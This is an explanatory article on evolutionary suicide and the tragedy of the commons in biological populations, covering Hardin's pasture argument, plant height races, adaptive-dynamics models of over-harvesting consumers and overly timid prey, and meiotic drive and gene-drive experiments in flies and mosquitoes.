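# Evolutionary Suicide and the Tragedy of the Commons in Biological Populations

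## What are evolutionary suicide and the tragedy of the commons?

A tragedy of the commons occurs when individuals compete over a shared resource in a way that reduces it and so lowers everyone's fitness, the number of surviving offspring each individual leaves. The phrase comes from an essay about overgrazed pasture and human population growth, and biologists now apply it to viruses, bacteria, bees and trees. Evolutionary suicide occurs when natural selection drives a viable population extinct by favouring traits with which it cannot persist. A tragedy of the commons can lead to evolutionary suicide if competition continues until both the resource and the population are gone, but the population may also survive, worse off than it could have been.

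### Shares and totals

Under natural selection, a version of a heritable trait becomes more common when its carriers leave more offspring than carriers of other versions, regardless of the size of the next generation. A version whose carriers leave three offspring each will replace one whose carriers leave two, even if everyone left five before it appeared.

Take ten individuals who live off one resource, each of whom leaves five offspring as long as all ten use it lightly. One of them starts to take an extra unit. The extra unit earns its user 1 offspring and costs the group 3. All ten share that cost equally, at 0.3 each, so the user gains 0.7 and the group loses 2. The habit is heritable, and it spreads:

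| Heavy users among the ten | Offspring of each heavy user | Offspring of each light user | Total offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.0 | 50 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 48 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 40 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 32 |
| 10 | 3.0 | – | 30 |

Wherever both kinds are present, a heavy user leaves one more offspring than a light user, so heavy use spreads at every stage. The total number of offspring falls by 2 each time. At the end everyone leaves three offspring when everyone could have left five, and a single individual who went back to light use would leave only 2.3. Biologists call light use restraint, which means using a shared resource less than would maximise one's own share of the next generation.

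More generally, if an extra unit gives its user a benefit *b* and causes a total loss *c* shared equally among a group of *n* users, the user's net gain is *b* − *c*/*n* and the group's is *b* − *c*. The two have opposite signs whenever *c* lies between *b* and *nb*, which in the example means between 1 and 10. Someone who calculated their own advantage would stop once the loss passed 10. Selection among the ten would still favour heavier use, because a loss shared equally doesn't change who leaves more offspring than whom. At a loss of 20, the first heavy user leaves four offspring instead of five, but its neighbours leave three.

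That last result assumes that the ten are the entire population and that it is well-mixed, meaning every individual is equally likely to meet or compete with every other. If the ten also compete with other groups, their total starts to matter. Group selection is selection that arises because some groups survive longer or produce more descendants than others.

Biologists were slow to recognize that adaptation can harm a population. Darwin wrote in 1859 that "natural selection acts solely by and for the good of each", and according to Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, most evolutionary ecologists still expected adaptation to make populations safer well into the 1990s. According to *Price's equation made clear* (2020), biologists in the first half of the twentieth century commonly assumed that whatever benefits an individual must also benefit its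 group and its species. As an example of such reasoning, *Ronald Fisher and group selection* (2025) cites the proposal that a species lowers its own reproduction in anticipation of scarcity.

Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, came closer to the difficulty. According to his 1930 theorem, selection steadily raises a population's mean fitness. But no population can keep growing faster forever, so Fisher supposed that a deteriorating environment cancels the gains. He listed mutation, geology, climate and other organisms among the causes. Dieckmann and Ferrière attribute the deterioration to the evolving population itself. As the table shows, a heavy user does well among light users but increasingly badly as heavy users become more common.

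*Causes of maladaptation* (2019) distinguishes overcrowding from the evolution of greater appetite. When a population becomes too dense and damages its food supply, its numbers fall and the food may recover. Selection for heavier consumption per head can degrade the environment even if numbers don't rise, and a fall in numbers does not by itself remove the inherited appetite.

### From Lloyd's pasture to biology

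William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford political economist, published the pasture argument in 1833, in two lectures on the checks to population. If a man adds cattle to his own fully stocked field, they take food from the cattle he already has there. On a common, they take most of their food from other people's cattle. Lloyd thought that both kinds of pasture have a point of saturation, beyond which no prudent man adds cattle, but that this point differs between the two.

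The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *Tragedy of the Commons*, gave the argument its name and a bleaker ending. Each herdsman asks what one more animal is worth to him. He keeps the proceeds, so his gain is nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the overgrazing, so his part of the loss is only a fraction of −1. He adds the animal, then another, and every other herdsman does the same "without limit", until they have ruined the pasture. (Read literally, these figures describe a group that breaks even, since the whole loss is −1 against a gain of +1. A tragedy requires the total damage to exceed the gain, which is why the ten users above lose 3.)

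Hardin's main subject was human population growth, and he concluded that people would have to give up the freedom to breed. He did not trust appeals to conscience, because they select against the people who heed them. People who respond more to a plea for smaller families have fewer children. If children tend to take after their parents in this, whether through genes or upbringing, each generation will contain fewer people who respond. Hardin preferred private property where someone can fence the resource, and elsewhere taxes and laws, which he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He later said that he should have written of the *unmanaged* commons. That correction is fair, since herders who make and enforce rules about grazing are not in the situation he described.

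He did not extend the analogy to other species. He thought birds escape the problem because parents that raise too many chicks cannot feed them and so leave fewer descendants. But this protects a population only when the parents that over-breed are the ones harmed. If their extra chicks eat food that every nest depends on, the parents are in the same position as the herdsman.

Evolutionary biologists took up the argument later. Leigh's 1977 paper *How does selection reconcile individual advantage with the good of the group?* is an early example. The phrase "tragedy of the commons" became widely used in the field only around the turn of the century, and different authors meant different things by it. In *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology*, Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007) tried to distinguish these meanings. They also described a puzzle. People who escape such traps do so through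 negotiation and sanctions. Bacteria and trees can do neither in any human sense, yet many of their populations have not destroyed the resources they live on.

### What individuals can ruin

Rankin and colleagues classify the resources at risk by where they come from. Some, like Hardin's pasture, exist before anyone competes for them. They give the example of a bacterium surrounded by phages, viruses that infect bacteria. The bacterium is the phages' resource, and competition among phages can favour greater virulence, the harm a parasite does to its host, usually measured as the added death rate. Phages that become virulent enough destroy the bacteria they need.

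Other resources exist only because individuals cooperate to make them. Yeast cells produce an enzyme, invertase, that breaks down sucrose into sugars the whole group can use. This is a public good, a benefit that some individuals spend resources to produce and others can use without contributing. A cell that consumes the sugars but makes no invertase is a cheater, an individual that uses a public good without contributing its share. If cheaters outgrow producers, the supply of enzyme falls.

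The remaining kind of shared resource is harder to see because it is the absence of conflict. Individuals create it for one another through restraint, and they can lose it while every physical resource stays intact. The standard example is plant height. Sunlight arrives at the same rate whatever the plants do, but a plant slightly taller than its neighbours catches more of it and shades them, so selection favours height. Growing taller takes wood, and material that goes into wood cannot go into seeds. Once all the plants have grown taller, each gets about as much light as before but has less material left for seeds. Rankin and colleagues compare this to a theatre where the front rows stand up, so everyone behind has to stand too and nobody sees any better.

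*Competitive games among plants*, from the University of Texas at Austin, uses a simple model that Farrior published in 2014 to show how far plants' race for height can go. Taller plants repeatedly invade a shorter stand because they take light from their neighbours. Once they have taken over, each plant gets the same light as before but puts more resources into height. If the plants share light completely, the invasions continue until the stand produces no offspring. If each plant partly holds its own patch of light, a taller plant shades itself as well as its neighbours and gets only half the benefit. The race then stops while the stand can still reproduce, though at a fraction of its potential rate.

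Actual vegetation looks more like the second version. In *Plant height and evolutionary games*, Falster and Westoby (2003) interpret the vertical structure of the world's vegetation as an outcome of arms races that is inefficient for plant growth. There is direct experimental evidence for a similar contest underground. In 2001 Gersani and colleagues grew soybeans in separate or shared pots, with the same resources per plant. Plants that shared a pot grew more fine roots and put less into seeds.

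Competition is tragic only when the contest itself uses up resources and so lowers the total output. If one plant takes all the light from another and then produces as much seed as the two would have produced without competing, total seed production is unchanged, even though the loser is worse off.

Some biologists would reserve the name "tragedy of the commons" for Hardin's case. Dionisio and Gordo (2006), in *The tragedy of the commons, the public goods dilemma*, argue that consuming a common resource and contributing to a common good are not simply opposites. Economists distinguish the two by rivalry, or whether one individual's use leaves less for the rest. In evolutionary terms, they differ in how much competition within the group affects fitness. The distinction has some practical importance because a pasture can regrow when grazing eases, whereas a good that cooperators make disappears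 with the last of them. Rankin and colleagues keep the wider usage because in all these cases a trait that benefits the individual lowers the success of the group.

### From waste to collapse

Lloyd's herders stop at a saturation point, whereas Hardin's never stop. Biologists need terms for both outcomes, and for the case where nothing goes wrong. Rankin and colleagues call a conflict resolved when individuals could gain by competing selfishly but the group suffers no harm from such competition. Policing, meaning behaviour or mechanisms that suppress selfish competition within a group, can resolve a conflict. Some apparently resolved conflicts may never have been conflicts. For example, if a meerkat standing guard is itself safer for being watchful, it has nothing to gain by shirking, even though guarding looks generous.

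A component tragedy lowers a population's success but doesn't drive it extinct. The word "component" comes from research on the Allee effect, which is lower growth per individual at low population density. A component Allee effect reduces one part of fitness, such as the chance of finding a mate, without necessarily reducing overall growth. A strong Allee effect creates a threshold density below which a population dies out.

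A collapsing tragedy destroys the shared resource completely, and the population too if the resource is essential. Yeast that lost its invertase, for example, would suffer a collapsing tragedy but survive if it had another sugar to live on.

The same trait can fall at different points on this scale. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, more larvae develop into queens than is best for the colony, which survives with fewer workers than it could use. If every larva became a queen, the colony would collapse. Judging how severe a case is requires a baseline, and Rankin and colleagues endorse Foster's suggestion of comparing the group with one whose members all share the same interests and do what is best for the group. It can also be useful to measure how far the group is from total collapse.

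The ten users end in a component tragedy, because three offspring each is more than enough to replace them. If they had started from 2.8 offspring instead of five, the same steps would have taken them to 0.8, which is too few to replace them.

### Extinction by adaptation

A population that keeps shrinking from that point commits evolutionary suicide. Dieckmann and Ferrière define the process in terms of traits. Mutation and selection carry a population, one successful mutant after another, across a boundary beyond which it cannot persist. Whether a mutant can invade depends on its invasion fitness, the long-term growth rate it has while rare in the environment set by the established population. The last mutants to invade can have high invasion fitness while the older type is still abundant, yet they could not survive on their own. As they spread, they reduce the older type, and with it the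 conditions that allowed them to spread.

Dieckmann and Ferrière distinguish evolutionary suicide from two milder processes. In evolutionary deterioration, selection keeps lowering a population's numbers, though not to zero, until chance events eventually drive it extinct. In evolutionary collapse, numbers drop abruptly to a low level at which the population can still persist. Other authors call evolutionary suicide "Darwinian extinction" or "self-extinction", and *Approaches to Macroevolution* (2017) extends these names to cases in which selection only pushes a species into a state where chance makes extinction inevitable.

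Evolutionary suicide is closely linked to the tragedy of the commons. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, point out that in both, a strategy that benefits individuals while it is rare can degrade the environment once it is common. They trace the idea to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who argued in 1932 that natural selection makes the members of a rare and scattered species better at coping with their surroundings, but that "as soon as a species becomes fairly dense matters are entirely different", because its members begin to compete with one another. The height race was an early example of this, and extinction is the extreme outcome.

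Extinction is usually explained by a change in the environment to which the species could not adapt, as Parvinen (2005) notes in *Evolutionary suicide*. Evolutionary suicide needs no outside change, and the population does adapt, but its adaptation drives it extinct. Faster evolution might save a species from a changing climate, but it would hasten evolutionary suicide.

Small populations face a different danger, the build-up of harmful mutations. When few individuals breed, slightly harmful mutations can spread by chance to the whole population, even though selection opposes them. These mutations shrink the population further, which strengthens the role of chance. In evolutionary suicide, by contrast, selection itself spreads the fatal trait.

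The word "suicide" can also misleadingly suggest self-sacrifice. Some single-celled parasites undergo programmed death, and *The Meaning of Death* (2011) examines how natural selection could favour this. Selection can do so if the death helps other cells that carry the same trait, because the trait can then spread even though the individual dies. This depends on relatedness, which is how much more likely a partner is than a random member of the population to carry the same heritable trait. In evolutionary suicide, no individual sacrifices anything. Each successful mutant outbreeds its neighbours until the population dies out.

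The central question Rankin and colleagues left open was how often populations resolve such conflicts and how often they go extinct because of them. Their catalogue of studies contains about a dozen component tragedies and about as many cases where something prevented the tragedy. Only two entries are collapses, one a potential outcome in microbes and the other a theoretical prediction about fish. These proportions are a poor guide to nature at large because the catalogue includes only work that explicitly uses the language of the commons and, more seriously, because a collapse tends to destroy the population that a biologist would have studied. Twelve years later, *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* (2019) still described evolutionary suicide as common in ecological models but little examined by empirical workers.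 Even a complete survey of populations alive today would not show how many others went extinct through evolutionary suicide, since living populations descend from those that did not collapse and may well have defences against the most common cheaters for that reason.

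## How can adaptation drive a population to extinction?

Most of what biologists know about evolutionary suicide comes from mathematical models, in which they can trace each step of a population's path to extinction. The usual method, adaptive dynamics, treats evolution as a long series of contests between a resident type, which makes up the current population, and a mutant that differs from it slightly in one heritable trait.

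### Residents and mutants

The modeller first works out where the resident population settles, whether at a steady density or in a repeating cycle. The modeller then introduces a mutant too rare to affect the rest of the population. The mutant's growth rate while rare is called its invasion fitness. The resident's long-term growth rate is zero because its population has settled, so a mutant spreads if its invasion fitness is positive and dies out if it is negative. When the mutation is small, a mutant that spreads normally replaces the resident. The modeller then repeats these steps with the mutant as the new resident.

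As these steps accumulate, the trait may reach a value at which no mutant with a slightly different value can invade, and stop changing there. Or it may reach a value at which the population cannot persist.

In Dieckmann and Ferrière's equation for the average pace of this process, the trait changes faster when mutations are frequent or large, when there are many individuals to produce them, and when fitness rises steeply with the trait. Nguyen and Vural (2021), in *Extinction in complex communities as driven by adaptive dynamics*, caution that this method applies only to asexual, well-mixed communities in which mutations are rare.

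### A consumer that harvests too hard

Parvinen and Dieckmann apply the method to a consumer that lives on one living resource. Let *N* be the density of the resource and *C* the density of the consumers:

d*N*/d*t* = *N*(*aN*/(1 + *N*) − *d* − *d′N*) − *sCN*

d*C*/d*t* = *esNC* − (*m* + *m′C*)*C*

The first term in the brackets is the resource's birth rate per head. It rises from zero towards *a* as the resource becomes denser, which is an Allee effect. The resource dies at a fixed rate *d*, plus *d′N* from crowding, and consumers remove *sCN* of it. The harvesting intensity *s* is the trait that evolves. Consumers turn food into offspring with efficiency *e*, and they die at a basic rate *m*, plus *m′C* from competition with one another.

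Parvinen and Dieckmann set *a* = 18, *d* = 1, *d′* = 8, *e* = 0.9, *m* = 0.1 and *m′* = 6. With these values and no consumers, the resource has a stable equilibrium at *N* = 1 and an unstable one at *N* = 0.125. After a disturbance, the resource returns to *N* = 1 unless it has fallen below 0.125, in which case it dies out.

Suppose a mutant harvests with intensity *s*\*. While rare, it grows at the rate *es*\**N* − *m* − *m′C*. The resident's rate has the same form, with *s* in place of *s*\*, and equals zero at equilibrium. Subtracting the resident's rate from the mutant's gives *eN*(*s*\* − *s*), which is positive whenever *s*\* > *s* and some resource remains, so a mutant that harvests harder than the resident always invades under these conditions.

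The table shows how repeated invasions affect both species. The last column has the same consumer but a different resource, which has no threshold and follows d*N*/d*t* = *N*(8 − 8*N* − *sC*).

| Harvesting intensity *s* | Stable resource level | Unstable resource level | Consumers at the stable level | Stable level of a resource without a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
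| 3 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| 4.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| 5 | – | – | 0 | 0.69 |
| 50 | – | – | 0 | 0.02 |

At first, harder harvesting benefits the consumers as a group because they were leaving food uneaten, and their density rises until the intensity reaches about 3.1. After that, every successful mutant leaves both species scarcer. Meanwhile, the stable resource level falls toward the rising unstable level, which is the tipping point between recovery and collapse when consumers are present. At *s* = 4.283 the two levels meet at a resource density of about 0.29 and vanish. Beyond that intensity, the only steady state for the two species is extinction.

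Selection favors the last step toward extinction just as it favors the earlier ones. When residents harvest at 4.28, a mutant that harvests at 4.30 grows at 0.9 × 0.31 × 0.02, or about 0.006 per unit of time. This rate is low but positive, so the mutant spreads. But a population that harvests at 4.30 can't sustain itself, so as the mutant takes over, the resource disappears, and then the consumers do too.

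The resource without a threshold faces the same consumer and the same selection, yet its density is still 0.75 when the first resource collapses. It falls to 0.02 at an intensity of 50 and keeps falling, but never reaches zero. It persists because its growth rate per head, before harvesting losses, is 8 − 8*N*, which rises as the resource becomes rarer. The first resource's growth rate per head peaks at 1 when *N* is 0.5, then declines as *N* falls further. Once harvesting has pushed it below that density, further depletion reduces its ability to replace what consumers take.

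### Why the transition must be sudden

In the first case, evolution is gradual but extinction is abrupt. As harvesting intensifies, the resource drops from 0.29 to zero in a single jump. Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann (2002), in *Evolutionary suicide and evolution of dispersal in structured metapopulations*, proved for a model of many linked local populations that evolutionary suicide requires such a jump. If population size declines smoothly to zero as the trait approaches some value, selection pushes the trait away from that value.

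Dieckmann and Ferrière show that if a single population's density falls smoothly to zero as a trait *x* decreases to a critical value *x*c, its growth near that point follows d*N*/d*t* = *r*[(*x* − *x*c) − *N*/*K*]*N*, where *r* and *K* are positive constants. The resident population settles at *N* = *K*(*x* − *x*c). At that density, a mutant with trait *x*\* has a per capita growth rate of *r*[(*x*\* − *x*c) − *N*/*K*] = *r*(*x*\* − *x*). A mutant can therefore spread only if its trait is larger than the resident's, and its spread makes the population larger and moves it further from the extinction point.

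A population about to dwindle to extinction has almost no effect on its surroundings, so every mutant in it grows at nearly the rate it would have alone. A mutant that couldn't persist alone therefore can't spread. The consumers lack this protection because the resource still has a density of 0.29 at the brink of extinction, which is enough to feed any mutant that harvests a little harder.

Evolutionary suicide requires both a possible jump to extinction and selection that carries the population towards it. Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, worked out what must hold at the point of collapse and showed that evolutionary suicide can occur in models of either single or linked populations.

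Selection can drive linked populations to extinction without making individuals greedier. In the model of Gyllenberg and colleagues, individuals live in patches of habitat, catastrophes occasionally empty a patch, and migrants resettle it. When migration is very dangerous, selection favours staying at home, so fewer and fewer individuals migrate. If small local populations cannot grow without immigrants, the whole network of populations collapses once dispersal falls below a critical rate.

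Boldin and Kisdi (2016), in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, found an exception to the theorem in models of infectious disease. The proof assumes that a mutant's growth rate is defined even when the population is extinct, which isn't true for some diseases. Mates seek each other out even when they are scarce, so a host may have as many sexual contacts in a small population as in a large one. The spread of a sexually transmitted pathogen then depends on the fraction of hosts that are uninfected. With no hosts left, that fraction is zero divided by zero, but it approaches a definite value as the hosts die out. Selection can therefore keep favoring the same change in the pathogen while the number of hosts falls continuously to zero. In one of their numerical examples, hosts and pathogen die out when the added death rate of infected hosts evolves past about 1.18.

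### Collapse through growing oscillations

The consumers in the main example compete by eating the same food and by directly raising one another's death rate. Parvinen and Dieckmann also study the case without direct competition, where *m′* is zero. A mutant's growth rate is then *es*\**N* − *m*, so the resource level *N* is the only part of the environment that affects it. The growth rate is zero when *N* = *m*/(*es*\*).

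This makes the outcome of any contest easy to predict. A consumer with an intensity of 0.15 breaks even at a resource level of 0.74, and one with an intensity of 0.16 breaks even at 0.69. When the first type holds the resource at 0.74, the second gets more food than it needs to break even. It multiplies until the resource falls to 0.69, where the first type starves. The ecologist David Tilman stated the general rule that, among consumers limited by a single resource, the one that reduces the resource to the lowest equilibrium level excludes the rest.

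Selection of this kind is called optimising because it steadily increases a fixed measure of performance, in this case the ability to live on little food. It seems unlikely to cause extinction, because the winner of each contest is the type that can survive in the worst conditions. Gyllenberg and Parvinen had also shown that two equilibria cannot collide and cause evolutionary suicide when the environment affects fitness through a single quantity. When *m′* is zero, there is only one equilibrium with both species present, so it has no other to collide with.

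Increasingly intense harvesting can destabilize both populations until they die out. At harvesting intensities below about 0.222, a small dip in the resource corrects itself because the survivors multiply faster. Above that threshold, the consumers' break-even resource density falls below 0.5, the density at which the resource grows fastest per head. A dip then slows the resource's growth, the consumers overshoot their food supply, and both species begin to cycle. Consumers multiply, eat the resource down and starve, which lets the resource recover and the consumers multiply again. The cycles widen as harvesting intensifies. At an intensity of about 0.2238, a downswing takes the resource too low to recover, and both species go extinct.

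The break-even level at that moment is still about 0.50, four times the resource's own threshold. The consumers die because of the swings around that level, not because they have evolved to need less food than the resource can stably provide. Under Tilman's rule the most efficient consumer wins, but as Parvinen and Dieckmann put it, that consumer may be too efficient, and the resource may not survive it. The collapse comes at about one-nineteenth of the harvesting intensity in the first example, because without direct competition the consumers become far more numerous.

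In their second example, a population of density *x* has density *sx*²*e*^(−*x*) in the next generation, where *s* is now a growth rate and *e* is the base of natural logarithms. This combines an Allee effect at low density with severe crowding at high density. The relative advantage of a type with a higher growth rate, *s*\*/*s*, no longer depends on how rare the type is, and it is the same whatever the state of the population. Selection therefore keeps raising *s*, and the population passes from steady numbers through cycles into chaos.

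The population goes extinct at a growth rate of about 19.63, because a single generation of very high density is then enough to cause a crash below the Allee threshold. At a growth rate of 20, for example, a density of 2 produces a density of 10.8 in the next generation. Severe crowding then reduces the density to 0.047 in the generation after that. The Allee threshold at this growth rate is about 0.053, so the population keeps shrinking.

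It is less clear how often selection would lead populations into such swings. In *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals*, Parvinen and Brännström (2016) modelled animals that compete for discrete sites, as apple maggots do for fruit. Each animal decides whether to settle in a site after seeing how many others are there. For most parameter values, selection made the animals avoid crowded sites, and the population size became steadier.

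Both routes to extinction appeared in special cases where an animal couldn't reproduce alone. When only pairs could breed and fecundity was high enough for chaos, selection against joining an existing pair could change the chaotic swings in density until one took the population below the Allee threshold. When trios could also breed, an animal that found a pair might do better to join it than to risk finding nothing else, even if three together produced fewer offspring than two. As trios filled the sites, total reproduction fell until the stable and unstable densities merged.

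### Prey that become too timid

Overuse of food is only one way to cross a threshold. Matsuda and Abrams (1994), in *TIMID CONSUMERS*, described prey that evolve to extinction by becoming too cautious. Prey that spend more time foraging have more offspring but expose themselves to predators. Vitale and Kisdi (2018), in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, restate the model as

d*n*/d*t* = *n*[*B*(*c*) − *d* − *δn* − *cβp*/(1 + *cβhn*)]

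Here *n* is the density of prey and *c* is their foraging effort. The birth rate *B*(*c*) rises with effort, and prey die of causes other than predation at the rate *d* + *δn*. The last term represents predation by a fixed density *p* of predators, which catch prey at a rate set by *β* and take time *h* to handle each one.

A predator that is handling one prey animal isn't hunting another. The share of predators that are searching is 1/(1 + *cβhn*), which falls when prey are plentiful and active. Prey thus protect one another by keeping predators occupied, which creates an Allee effect. A rare mutant that forages less gets the full benefit of its own caution but doesn't change the share of predators searching, because that depends on the behavior of the whole population.

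The equations can be worked through with values that Vitale and Kisdi use, *B*(*c*) = *c*/(1 + *c*), *d* = 0.1, *δ* = 0.25 and *β* = *h* = 1, together with a predator density of 0.5. Selection then favours less foraging at each of these steps:

| Foraging effort | Prey density | Share of predators searching | Death rate from predation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 1.85 | 12% | 0.24 |
| 3.00 | 1.52 | 18% | 0.27 |
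| 2.33 | 0.99 | 30% | 0.35 |

Each type of prey takes fewer risks than the one before, yet is more likely to be eaten, because timid prey are harder to catch and so more predators are out looking for them. The greater danger favours still more timidity. When effort falls just below 2.33, the stable density meets the Allee threshold and the prey die out.

This result depends on the strong assumption that predator numbers don't respond to the prey. That could hold for a generalist predator that lives mainly on something else. A specialist would become scarcer as its prey declined, which would reduce predation, and Matsuda and Abrams found that evolutionary suicide is then impossible in this model. Vitale and Kisdi show that the collapse also requires predators to spend time handling each victim, because otherwise the prey have no safety in numbers to lose. They also show that the prey can go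 extinct only by foraging less.

Vitale and Kisdi then gave the predator a second prey species, so that its numbers depended partly on each. Suicide remained possible, and they also found an indirect form. Evolution in the first prey species can allow the second to invade the community. This invasion then creates the conditions in which the first evolves to extinction.

### Warning signs and chance

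The two routes give different warnings. When a stable and an unstable equilibrium approach each other, numbers decline before the collapse. In the harvesting example, the resource falls from 0.67 to 0.43 as intensity rises from 3 to 4, then to 0.29 as intensity rises by less than 0.3 more. Parvinen and Dieckmann point out that managers of wild populations pay attention to declines, so this route at least gives them a chance to act. But a decline alone is weak evidence of a coming collapse, because the resource without a threshold also declines and never collapses. A steepening decline is stronger evidence, as is any sign that the resource reproduces poorly when it is sparse.

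When a population oscillates before going extinct, a manager who tracked only average numbers would miss the danger. The resource's average density over a full cycle stays at the consumer's break-even level, about half its undisturbed density, until extinction. The warning signs are the size of the oscillations and changes in their period. These signs may come late, as in Parvinen and Dieckmann's example, where harvesting intensity increases by less than 1% between the first sustained cycles and extinction.

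All these equations allow density to become arbitrarily small. Real populations consist of whole individuals, and a small population can die out by chance. If a density of 1 represents a thousand individuals, the resource without a threshold is down to about twenty when harvesting intensity reaches 50. Once selection has reduced the population that far, one hard winter could eliminate it.

In evolutionary deterioration, as distinct from evolutionary suicide, adaptation gradually shrinks a population until chance events can wipe it out. Dieckmann and Ferrière cite a model by Matsuda and Abrams in which large individuals outcompete small ones, but the habitat supports fewer of them. Body size therefore increases without limit while numbers keep falling. A later simulation that tracked individuals confirmed that chance then drives the population extinct. The theorem about sudden transitions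 does not rule out this slower route to extinction.

Oscillations are also more dangerous than they appear in the equations, because a population in deep cycles repeatedly falls to very low numbers, where chance events can wipe it out. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a model without an Allee effect in which selection raises the population's growth rate and average size but also widens its oscillations. The lowest points approach zero, so the risk of extinction increases with every successful mutant.

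Variation among individuals can delay extinction. Dieckmann and Ferrière simulated a sexual population in which competition favoured ever higher values of a trait, beyond the value best suited to the habitat. The population evolved towards its extinction boundary much as an asexual one would, but the individuals with the highest trait values crossed the boundary first. Their deaths relieved crowding for the others, which can keep such a population close to the boundary for a time. The less variation a population has, the closer it gets to the boundary and the greater its danger of extinction.

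### When the trait has a price

In the harvesting model, harvesting harder has no direct drawback for a mutant. Most real consumers that did so would need more energy, take more risks or have less time for other activities. Parvinen and Dieckmann name such drawbacks as the simplest natural safeguard against evolutionary suicide, but they don't model them.

Suppose that harvesting at intensity *s* also raises a consumer's death rate by 0.125*s*². For each extra unit of intensity, a slightly more intense harvester then gains 0.9*N* in births, where *N* is the resource level, and loses 0.25*s* in added deaths. These balance at an intensity of about 3, with the resource at 0.83. More intense harvesters invade when the population is below this intensity and less intense ones invade when it is above, so evolution stops well short of collapse. Consumers hold back only because harvesting more would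 reduce their own fitness.

An added death rate from harvesting prevents extinction only if it rises steeply enough. If it is only 0.005*s*², selection still favors harder harvesting at every intensity the population can reach, and the population collapses at about 4.5 instead of 4.28. Whether a model predicts extinction can therefore depend on how quickly a trait's harm to its bearer increases, which is often the part of the model with the least evidence behind it. Vitale and Kisdi call the curve that relates foraging to births the least justified element of their timid-prey model.

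How a species lives can protect it from evolutionary suicide. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* models a predator whose young compete for food with the species they will hunt as adults. Predators that perform better at one stage of life perform worse at the other. Without cannibalism, selection favours specialisation in one stage until the community shifts abruptly to a state without the predator. The prey species then keeps the shared food too scarce for young predators to mature, so the predator cannot return. If adults also eat the young of their own species, selection can instead lead to a balance between the two stages, and the predator survives.

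## Has selection been seen to destroy real populations?

Researchers have seen selection drive caged populations of flies and mosquitoes extinct. A selfish gene, meaning one that passes to more than its normal share of offspring, spread until one sex had almost disappeared. Cheaters in the soil bacterium *Myxococcus* have also destroyed laboratory populations. Evidence from wild animals is weaker. Traits that help males compete for mates sometimes seem to raise the risk of extinction, but in most of the studies either the experimenters imposed the trait or other causes remain possible.

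### Chromosomes that eliminate a sex

Most animal species produce about as many males as females. In Ronald Fisher's explanation, a son can expect more offspring than a daughter when males are scarce, because he has better mating prospects. Parents who produce mostly sons then have more grandchildren, so genes for producing sons spread until males are no longer scarce. The same reasoning applies to daughters when females are scarce.

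Hamilton (1967) showed that this argument fails for some genes on the sex chromosomes. In mammals and fruit flies, females have two X chromosomes and males have an X and a Y. A father passes his Y only to his sons, so having daughters does nothing to spread a gene on the Y. Hamilton imagined a mutant Y whose sperm always reach the egg ahead of X-bearing sperm. A male that carries it has only sons, and all of them inherit it. Biologists call this biased inheritance meiotic drive, and they call the gene or chromosome that causes it a driver.

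In Hamilton's calculation, each female has two offspring, and one male in 1,000 carries the mutant Y at the start. A mutant male leaves two sons for every one that a normal male leaves, so the ratio of mutant to normal males doubles each generation. With 1,000 of each sex at the start, these assumptions give the following numbers:

| Generation | Share of males with the mutant Y | Males | Females |
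|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 3% | 1,001 | 970 |
| 10 | 51% | 834 | 412 |
| 12 | 80% | 340 | 67 |
| 14 | 94% | 25 | 1 |
| 15 | 97% | 3 | fewer than 1 |

After five generations the population has lost only 3% of its females, but ten generations later it is extinct. The shortage of females doesn't slow the mutant Y, because its advantage over the normal Y is the same whether 1,000 females remain or ten.

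A driving X chromosome causes a shortage of males, but it spreads only about a third as fast as a driving Y, because an X spends about a third of its generations in males, where this kind of drive operates. At first it makes the population grow, since more of the offspring are female and one male can mate with several females. The population declines only once there are too few males to fertilise all the females.

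Lyttle tested Y-chromosome drive in *Experimental population genetics of meiotic drive systems*, a series of experiments on caged fruit flies. Lyttle imitated a driving Y with a strain in which the Y was joined to Segregation Distorter, a driver from another chromosome. Males of this strain fathered only sons. They were two to four times as fit as the ordinary laboratory flies they competed with, and the caged populations generally died out within about seven generations for lack of females.

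The method worked less well on wild-type flies that already carried suppressors, genes that block the driver. One population escaped by accumulating flies with extra sex chromosomes, including XXY females. About 4% of the eggs from such females contain two X chromosomes, and in fruit flies such an egg develops into a female even if a Y-bearing sperm fertilises it. Males that made only Y-bearing sperm could therefore father daughters.

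Geneticists have since built drivers to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria. *A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae* (Simoni, Hammond and colleagues, 2020) describes one that combines two devices in a single piece of DNA, inserted into *doublesex*, a gene that females need to develop normally. One device copies the insert from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit it instead of half. The other makes an enzyme that cuts up the X chromosome while sperm are forming, so about 93% of a male carrier's offspring are sons. Females with two copies of the insert are sterile.

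The team released carriers into four cages of 600 mosquitoes. In two cages the insert started at a frequency of 25%, and the populations died out in generations 5 and 6. In the other two it started at 2.5%, and the populations died out in generations 9 and 13. No resistance to the drive evolved. The researchers had chosen a part of *doublesex* where they knew from earlier work that resistance seldom develops.

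Earlier versions, which the team had inserted into other genes, failed because they reduced their carriers' fertility too much. One disappeared from its cages after two generations. Another persisted for eight generations without taking over and left the population about 65% male. A driver can destroy a population only if it is fairly harmless to the individuals that carry it.

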